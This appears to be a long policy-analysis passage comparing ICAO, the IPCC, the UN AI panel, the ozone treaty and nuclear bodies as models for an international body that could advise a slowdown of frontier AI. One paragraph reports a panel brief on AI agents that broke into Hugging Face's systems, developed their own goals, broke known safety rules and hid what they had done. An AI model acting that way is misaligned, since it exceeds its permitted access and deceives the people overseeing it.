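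It would have more trouble acting quickly. The same paper proposed giving states at least three months to comment on a draft and another three to disapprove of the adopted text. In the grid case, those steps would last until October, when the delay was supposed to end. ICAO's Council may skip the consultation in urgent cases, but the disapproval period would still take up half the delay. The paper also proposed amending each set of standards at most once a year, but Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's view that computing thresholds for AI may need revision every couple of months.

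An AI body would need a faster procedure, such as a delay that takes effect at once but does not bind a state that objects within ten days. In aviation, one country's lower standard does limited damage because others can refuse its aircraft. But if China objected to an AI delay on the ninth day, American companies would be waiting while their Chinese rival went ahead, and Washington would probably want to opt out as well. The body could avoid this by continuing the delay only if neither government objected. Each would then know on the tenth day whether the other was also waiting, although a single objection would end the delay for everyone.

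### Duties written in advance

A recommendation can also trigger a duty already in national law. American regulations require foreign airlines that fly to the United States to meet the safety standards in one of the Chicago Convention's annexes, as the FAA explains. The United States, not ICAO, has the power to keep an airline out of the American market, and it uses ICAO's standards to decide when to do so.

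The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* checks whether each country's regulator can enforce the standards, rather than rating individual airlines. Altman's proposal to certify countries would presumably work similarly. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, and the country's airlines could not start new flights to the United States, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows Costa Rica back in the top category by April 2025.

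This kind of pressure works on Costa Rica because its airlines need American passengers. The United States and China have huge markets of their own, and all three companies in the grid case are based in those two countries. Other countries could refuse to buy the models, but the body would need help from the American and Chinese governments to stop the training.

Those governments could pass the necessary laws beforehand. A law might require any company whose model shows a named danger to wait six months once the body reports it. The recommendation on 1 April would then trigger a duty that legislators had already debated, so nobody would have to write a law during an emergency.

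American courts might not let an international body's decision take effect so automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce as law decisions that the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had made after adopting it. A safer statute would leave the final decision to an American agency but require the agency, once it receives the body's report, to open a case and hold back the model until it decides. Amodei's November principles already include a waiting period that an agency could extend, and the body's recommendation could be one ground for extending it.

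A company could put the same trigger into its own safety policy by pledging to wait whenever the body advises it, if the other leading companies have made the same pledge. This would need no legislation, but a company can rewrite its policy when waiting becomes expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic, which proposed the slowdown, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A contract with financial penalties would be harder to abandon than a policy, but it would need an exemption from competition law.

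If the body can issue a binding order, the American and Chinese governments would have to enforce it against the companies. If either government refuses, other members may have legal grounds to retaliate, but the response would depend on what they are willing to do.

A binding order might also come later than advice. Governments would probably accept a power to issue such orders only with protections, such as hearings, a high standard of proof and perhaps a veto for each of the largest states. Three evaluators' reports might be enough for a recommendation on 1 April, but an order might have to wait until other testers had repeated the results and both governments had agreed. By then, one of the models could be on sale.

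### Is advice without compulsion worthless?

Codex and ICAO show that a text can gain force after experts have written it. They do not show that advice works on its own, because countries that ignore their standards can face tariffs or closed markets. A sceptic could fairly say that countries comply only because of these penalties.

Whether advice can work without any power to enforce it depends on what the companies want. Suppose a company in the grid case assigns a value of 3 to everybody waiting, 1 to everybody releasing, and 0 to waiting while the others release. If it assigns 4 to the head start it gets by releasing while the others wait, it does better by releasing whether or not the others wait, and a letter will not change its mind. If it values that head start at only 2, perhaps because it fears being blamed for a blackout, it would rather wait if the others wait too.

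This second company has to guess the chance, *p*, that its rivals will wait. Waiting is worth 3*p* and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the company does better on average by waiting if *p* is above one half. The body's advice can raise *p* by giving everyone the same dates, and published replies can raise it further. Closed markets and lawsuits instead make the head start less valuable. If ignoring the advice cost the first company foreign sales worth 2, its head start would also be worth only 2, and it would have reason to care what its rivals did.

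Non-binding advice therefore will not restrain a company determined to get ahead, but it can help one that only fears slowing down alone. The leading companies say they are closer to the second kind. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk have backed Amodei's call for pacing, though Stokel-Walker notes that they have not helped to work out the details. None of their companies has yet had to turn down revenue at an outside body's request.

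### Would compulsion keep the main states out?

The United States and China both belong to ICAO and the WTO, so binding rules do not always keep them from joining. ICAO's Chicago Convention had 188 member states by June 2003. They joined because international air travel depends on common rules and recognised certificates, and because the Convention places few demands on governments in the areas where they are most sensitive. It exempts military, customs and police aircraft and lets states depart from standards by giving notice. A similar exemption for military AI would make a treaty easier to sign but could leave some of the most dangerous systems outside it.

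Governments that join may also not keep supporting the body. The United States, unhappy with several rulings, blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. A government that accepted an AI body's orders could likewise withhold staff or money after the first order it disliked.

Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that shared access to frontier AI could give states a reason to take part. That might attract countries with no leading AI company, but it would offer less to the United States and China, which already have several. Each of those two might want assurance that the other is slowing down too, and a purely voluntary arrangement cannot provide much of that.

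The objection to compulsion applies most strongly to a power to order a halt, and much less to a duty to give information, which states already accept under the SPS Agreement and Article 38. An AI treaty could similarly require governments to pass on evaluators' findings and answer any recommendation within two weeks, while keeping the delay itself advisory. In the grid case, the body would have replies from Washington and Beijing by 15 April, with most of the six months still ahead.

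## Could a scientific panel like the IPCC advise a slowdown?

The US and Chinese governments would find a recommendation harder to dismiss if both had already accepted the evidence behind it. The IPCC exists to bring governments to that kind of agreement about climate change. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and governments then endorse the result.

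### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments first decide whether to commission a report, and they approve its outline. *Governmental Approval*, a study of their role, describes struggles at this stage over who controls the report's narrative. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts. Under the panel's procedures (IPCC, 2013), the elected leaders of each working group, which covers one part of the subject, such as the physical science, choose the lead authors. They aim for a mix of views, regions, sexes and experience. Even after three decades, the IPCC (2026) noted in a paper for a March 2026 meeting that its rules do not make clear whether the choice belongs to each working group's leaders or to the leadership of the whole panel.

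IPCC authors send a first draft to outside experts for review, normally for eight weeks, and a revised draft to experts and governments for at least eight more. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee how the authors handle comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see what a government tried to change.

Governments accept the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and try to reach consensus on all of it. The summary is the part most officials read. The authors advise on whether it still matches the chapters. A government can therefore get a sentence it dislikes softened or dropped from the summary, but it has much less influence over the chapters.

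Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years. Special reports are quicker, but the one on 1.5 °C of global warming, which governments requested in December 2015, still took until October 2018. The reading periods alone include eight weeks for experts, eight for governments and normally four before the final session. In the grid example, they would use up 20 of the delay's 26 weeks.

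### Why a neutral panel cannot say "slow down"

Besides speed, another obstacle is that IPCC reports can describe what a policy would do but cannot recommend it. The panel's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. For example, the IPCC's 2018 report found that in scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5 °C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. A government that rejected the 1.5 °C target could still agree with both figures.

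Advice to slow AI would break this rule. Whoever gives such advice has to decide how much risk is too much, and how many new medicines and how much income or military advantage people should give up to reduce that risk. Two governments can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about these choices.

A neutral panel could copy the conditional form of the 2018 report and say that if governments want to keep the chance of losing control of AI below some level, capability can grow by no more than a certain amount a year. Climate scientists can put numbers in such statements because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, but nobody can yet do this for AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI wrote in September that there was "no reliable estimate" of how likely outcomes such as human extinction are (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026,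 *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). For now, conditional statements about AI would have to be much vaguer, for example that present safeguards would probably fail on the next generation of models.

Such statements can still cause disputes. The UN climate treaty commits governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. In 2001 IPCC authors published the "burning embers" chart, which used bars of colour to show how risks grow with temperature. They wanted governments to decide where danger began. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a reviewer for the US government objected that even implying there was enough evidence to judge this came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the chart put the danger too high up the scale. For a later version, Britain proposed removing the dotted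 lines that marked the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets, so that the chart would look neutral. An AI panel that tried to show when development had gotten ahead of safety would face the same dispute and have less data to work with.

The IPCC benefits from its neutrality. In its early years it was also a forum for debating policy, which several developing countries disliked because scientists from rich countries dominated the panel. In 1990 governments moved the bargaining to a separate negotiating committee. Since then they have been able to argue about who should cut emissions without reopening the science each time, and Mahony writes that people still treat the reports as a "scientific gold standard". Governments also find it awkward to dispute a summary they have approved line by line. If the United States and China both endorsed a finding about AI this way, it would be valuable even without a recommendation.

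Working by consensus can make a panel too cautious. Mahony cites research by Brysse and colleagues, who concluded that IPCC reports tend to "err on the side of least drama", because authors who need consensus leave out findings that are uncertain or controversial. The 2007 report, for instance, excluded some extreme projections of sea-level rise. The case for slowing AI rests heavily on severe outcomes whose probability experts dispute, so a panel that worked by consensus might leave out the evidence that matters most.

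### The UN's panel on AI

The UN designed its AI panel to work faster than the IPCC. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the resolution, the panel issues "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" each year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

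The "non-prescriptive" requirement bars the panel from advising a slowdown, just as the IPCC's principles bar the IPCC from giving such advice. The restriction to "existing research" is nearly as limiting, because the panel has no right to test a model or demand a company's unpublished results. In the grid example, it would learn about the danger only if the companies or their evaluators published it. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI.

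The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

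Governments do not approve the panel's reports. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested that a council of 40 states approve each annual report, by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Any state could have recorded its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would also have required a two-thirds vote. The General Assembly left this council out of the panel's design. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report within four months, on 1 July. But because no government has endorsed the findings, any government can dismiss them more easily than it could an IPCC summary.

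The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions, but by the time it exists they may be too late to act. This dilemma is close to an argument for a slowdown, which would allow time for the evidence to emerge, but the panel did not draw that conclusion.

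In September it published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that agents trained by today's methods can develop their own goals, break safety rules that they know about and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The brief shows that an international panel can assess a single incident within months. But the panel had to rely on what others had already found, and it again did not advise anyone to slow down.

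Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue. The first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, Stokel-Walker reported. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The next is due in New York in May 2027, when the co-chairs are also supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The resolution does not give the Dialogue power to set a limit on AI development or to recommend one to companies.

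The General Assembly can reconsider both institutions during its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. It could also pass a new resolution sooner, though the US government has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so they could already ask it for a regular brief on how much AI research is being done by AI systems. They would have to change its mandate to ask it to recommend a slowdown.

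### Is the panel independent enough?

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, points out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The resolution also left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas member governments write the IPCC's.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raised further problems in July. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests. Although its job includes documenting disagreement, its report presents a "broad consensus" and does not show who disagreed about what. The panel warned that developers test their own systems, but it relied heavily on developers' evidence. The critics stressed that none of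 this proves anyone has captured the panel. They also asked whether governments filter its work. The preliminary report is fairly reassuring on this, because the panel wrote that it had "full discretion" over the content.

These gaps would matter much more if the panel gave advice. Readers can check a summary of published research against its sources, but a recommendation to hold back a model that will earn billions rests on judgement. If a rival's employee sat on the panel, the model's developer would have an easy reason to reject the recommendation. The panel could remove much of this problem with little effort by publishing members' interests and excluding those with a stake in the decision.

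In October three of the same critics objected to the brief on Hugging Face. They thought the panel had treated a failure of corporate security and oversight as a mysterious property of AI agents, and they wanted more emphasis on making companies liable for damage. If OpenAI was merely careless, better security and lawsuits may be enough, and a slowdown would be a strange response. But if ordinary training gives agents goals that nobody intended, developers may need more time to learn how to prevent it. The criticism is somewhat overstated, since the panel called neglected basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". Still, it shows how much a supposedly neutral panel can influence policy by choosing which incident to study and how to describe it.

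### The International AI Safety Report

An older report, the International AI Safety Report, already does part of this work. The British government commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers schools, farming and jobs. About 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), including people nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

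Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text. The chair "has ultimate responsibility for it", according to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's science department, DSIT. This arrangement makes the report easier to finish on time. The writers found a yearly report too slow for the field, so they issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026.

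The report makes no policy recommendations either. Its writers could probably produce a short assessment of one danger in a few weeks, about as fast as a slowdown would require. If the report and the UN panel reached the same alarming conclusion, governments should not count this as two independent confirmations, because they share a chair and draw on much of the same research, and the panel cites the report.

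### How the ozone treaty turns findings into deadlines

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, connects science to decisions much more closely. It limits how much of each chemical countries can produce and consume, and the limits fall on set dates. At least every four years, member countries must reassess these limits using reports from expert panels. There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics.

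After an assessment, the parties can "adjust" the limits and dates. Any party can propose an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no country has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

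So far the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that holds out knows that the others can outvote it.

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, shows how expert panels can inform a treaty's deadlines. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrialised countries would phase out the main CFCs by 2000. In late 1991 the science panel reported that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes was thinning not only in winter but also in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors in strong sunlight. The technology panel found that industrialised countries could stop nearly all use of CFCs by the mid-1990s. In November 1992 the parties met in Copenhagen and brought the deadline forward four years, to 1 January 1996, with exemptions for essential uses such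 as asthma inhalers. The change took effect in September 1993. Developing countries had a later schedule.

At Copenhagen, the parties also wanted to control new chemicals, including the HCFCs that were replacing CFCs. This was much harder than moving a date, because they had to amend the treaty, and the amendment bound only the countries that ratified it.

American law already provided for the earlier date, because in 1990 Congress had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic phase-out whenever the parties tightened the treaty's schedule. The 2006 court ruling described earlier concerned decisions about exemptions, which had no such clear backing in American law.

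The science panel described the damage, the technology panel described what was feasible, and governments chose the 1996 deadline without needing the panels to recommend it. Other factors also influenced the decision. In February 1992, after NASA measured record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the far north, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end production by the end of 1995. Chemical companies were also preparing substitutes to sell.

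### What an AI panel would need to do the same

An AI panel could therefore remain neutral and still help bring about a slowdown. Governments would have to make the larger changes, and they would first need an agreement that sets a number they could later adjust. The parties to the ozone agreement could move a date because they had already accepted a schedule. For AI, the number might be a cap on the size of training runs or the length of Amodei's waiting period for using new models in AI research.

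Suppose the United States, China and other countries agree to a 30-day wait that they can extend after an assessment. The panel reports that AI systems now do most of the research at the leading companies, and that human reviewers miss half of the faults that testers plant in the systems' work. A second report estimates what a longer wait would cost and how much extra checking it would allow. The governments then extend the wait to 90 days for everyone. If they will not accept a binding vote, they could instead recommend 90 days at the same meeting and ask each company for a reply.

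A panel advising a slowdown would need information that the UN panel has no right to demand. The ozone technology panel drew many of its experts from companies that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals, because those experts knew which substitutes worked. An AI panel would need industry experts too, along with test results from unreleased models and much stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the UN has published so far. If it had to ignore military systems, governments would suspect that the riskiest work had moved into military programs.

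The whole procedure would have to be faster than the 1992 adjustment, which took about two years from the scientific report to legal effect and was quick for a treaty. Governments could shorten the notice period to days and agree to meet within a week or two of an urgent finding, but only if they had worked out the options in advance.

The hardest part of the ozone precedent to copy is the chemistry. Scientists could measure chlorine in the atmosphere without any company's permission and estimate how much lower it would be if production stopped sooner. Factories could also switch to CFC substitutes and stay in business. AI researchers have no comparable measure of danger, and a company that slows down has no substitute product to sell. An AI panel's estimates would be much easier to dispute, so governments would have to agree beforehand on which test results would be enough to change the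 number.

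## What can be learned from the nuclear bodies?

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Altman's model for an AI body, already have agreed numbers of this kind. If 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium go missing, someone might be able to build a bomb, and every government knows that figure in advance.

The IAEA has two main roles. It advises governments on the safety of reactors and other nuclear facilities, and it runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection used to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Neither role gives it a general power to advise a slowdown of nuclear development. Under its founding Statute (IAEA, 1956), it instead seeks to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

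### Safety advice that countries can decline

The IAEA publishes standards for designing, running and closing nuclear facilities. Countries must follow them in projects the IAEA assists, but otherwise each government decides whether to write them into its own law.

A government can also invite a peer review. Experienced reactor staff from other countries spend around three weeks at a plant, compare its practice with the standards and list what should improve. Some of them return about 18 months later to check progress. The host country can keep the report confidential.

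These reviewers can be blunt. In 1991 an IAEA team found the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, in such poor condition that the agency advised against running them unrepaired. In response, Bulgaria took two of them out of service for upgrades and later restarted them. It closed all four permanently between 2002 and 2006, but only because the European Union had made this a condition of membership.

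Governments have resisted making the IAEA's safety reviews compulsory. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested random reviews of about one reactor in ten over three years, but member states kept the reviews voluntary. The German government decided on its own to shut eight reactors that year.

An AI body could offer companies the same service. It would be useful to a company that wanted to find its own weaknesses, but a company in a hurry would have little reason to invite anyone.

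### How inspectors count nuclear material

Safeguards have a firmer legal basis. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

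Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 107, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap could come from measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft.

The IAEA uses "significant quantities" to decide which gaps matter. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The agency also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount has gone missing.

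| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The detection goals are based on how long it would take to turn each material into a bomb. A country could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within a few weeks, so inspectors aim to check it every month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more processing, so a yearly check is enough. An AI body could set its inspection schedule the same way. If a company could start using a new model for research 14 days after finishing it, an evaluator who visited every three months would usually arrive too late.

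Experts have disputed the quantities for decades. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figures were about eight times too high. Inspectors still use the figures because governments accept them. This suggests that an agreed threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong.

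Accounting also becomes less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

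Routine inspections cover places that a country has declared. If the IAEA thinks its information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has very rarely done so. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. It gives inspectors more information, such as on centrifuge manufacturing, and lets them visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

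When inspectors find a violation, the case passes from technical staff to governments. As *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out, the inspectors report to the director general, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can then formally find non-compliance, call on the country to correct it, and report it to the UN Security Council. No country has a veto on the Board, whereas five have one on the Council.

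### North Korea refuses an inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a few years, so North Korea had probably separated more. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

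In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

The United States then negotiated directly. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen facilities for eight years. In late 2002 the deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor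 another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection that Blix had requested.

The inspectors did their technical job well, exposing a false declaration with only a few samples. They could not make North Korea cooperate. But the plutonium freeze held for eight years, and the inspectors could confirm that it did, while North Korea was getting something in return. Critics of the 1994 deal would reply that the freeze only moved North Korea's weapons effort to uranium, which the inspectors were not there to watch. An AI agreement that capped the size of training runs could likewise push companies towards other ways of improving their models.

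### Iran, from a voluntary suspension to a referral

The IAEA came closest to advising a pause in September 2003, when its Board called on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment after inspectors found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years. Iran had no legal duty to suspend enrichment, but agreed to do so that October in talks with Britain, France and Germany. Despite disputes over what the suspension covered, Iran mostly kept to it until August 2005, when it began resuming work in stages.

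The Board then reported Iran to the Security Council, which in 2006 required Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran kept enriching, and the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board reminded Iran in June 2026 of its duty to suspend enrichment and cited the Council's resolution as the source of that duty.

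Iran followed a request for about two years and then disobeyed an order for much longer. This is only weak evidence that requests work better than orders, because Iran's circumstances had also changed. In 2003 its main enrichment plant was unfinished, American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq, and the Europeans were offering closer economic ties. By 2006 Iran had a new president and more to lose by stopping.

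The present crisis began on 12 June 2025, when the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cited years of unsatisfactory answers about uranium particles at undeclared locations. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

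Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began. As of November 2026, they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran suspended cooperation in late June, then signed an agreement in September on resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another critical resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began in February 2026.

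Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. About 265 kilograms of that was uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 they had not been able to for 17 months. The accounting system still shows how much uranium to look for, but not where it is.

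The Board was slow to use its powers. Under the Statute it must report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put this off for 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, listed the meetings at which the Board had given Iran more time and concluded that this had not improved Iran's cooperation. The Board voted to refer Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against.

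Russia and China can also block the Security Council. On 17 September they vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Council met on the referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because of the vetoes.

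Iran's foreign ministry blamed the American and Israeli bombing for what the Board calls non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The bombing cannot explain the Board's finding of June 2025, which came a day earlier, but it does help explain why inspectors have lost access since. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and raised concerns about keeping information on its programme confidential. The United States had just offered up to $20 million for such information.

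Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September, but that Iran allowed no other inspections that quarter. Later in November, a senior lawmaker said parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the NPT if Iran's leaders decided to, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

An AI body would have a similar problem with confidentiality. Its inspectors would know where the largest data centres are and how companies protect their models, which would help anyone trying to bomb the data centres or steal the models. China would probably not admit inspectors if it thought their reports would reach American military planners, and the United States would have the same worry about China.

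### The experts who came before a halt

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, in which rival great powers restrained themselves, may be a better precedent for an AI slowdown. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons, and the public increasingly feared radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March. American officials doubted that anyone could detect cheating, so the two sides agreed to put that question to scientists.

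The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. They had to decide only whether a control system could detect violations of a test ban, not whether testing should stop. They concluded that one could, using about 170 land stations and ten ships. The system would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors to tell explosions from earthquakes.

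The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The three countries hurried to finish their tests first, and the United States alone carried out more than 30 in the seven weeks before the talks. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, tested twice more in early November. None of the three tested again until September 1961.

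The experts' report helped make the halt possible by giving both sides a shared technical answer, but both governments were also already under pressure to stop. Nobody built the control system, and no treaty backed the moratorium. It depended on each side expecting the other to keep observing it.

The technical agreement did not last either. In January 1959 American officials presented new measurements from underground tests, which suggested that the stations would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions. Another American study found that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Soviet scientists rejected much of this, and another technical meeting that year ended in open disagreement. The two governments also could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

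France, which was outside the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history. It had clearly prepared to resume testing while the talks continued. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory, and left underground testing legal.

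Two problems from this history would probably recur with AI. Companies that learned in February of a pause starting in April would rush to begin or finish large training runs in March. Methods of detecting violations could also look adequate until someone discovered a new way to cheat, so both sides would need to agree from the start on a procedure for revising the agreement's technical basis.

### A test-ban organisation that leaves the verdict to states

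The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because 44 specific countries must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Even so, the organisation preparing for the treaty, known as the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. They detect vibrations in the ground and the oceans, very low sounds in the air, and traces of radioactive material.

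The CTBTO sends its data and analysis to member states, which make the final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test. Its monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. In those cases the data left little room for dispute, and the Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each test.

Smaller explosions are harder to detect. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but could reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The data therefore did not confirm the accusation, but could not rule out a smaller test.

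The CTBTO leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so it avoids having to accuse a member, and rivals can keep using the same data while they disagree about what it means. A body that advised a slowdown would lose some of these advantages, because its advice would imply a judgment about what the data means. It could keep some of them by having its technical staff publish their measurements first and a separate council decide what to recommend.

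### What an AI body could copy

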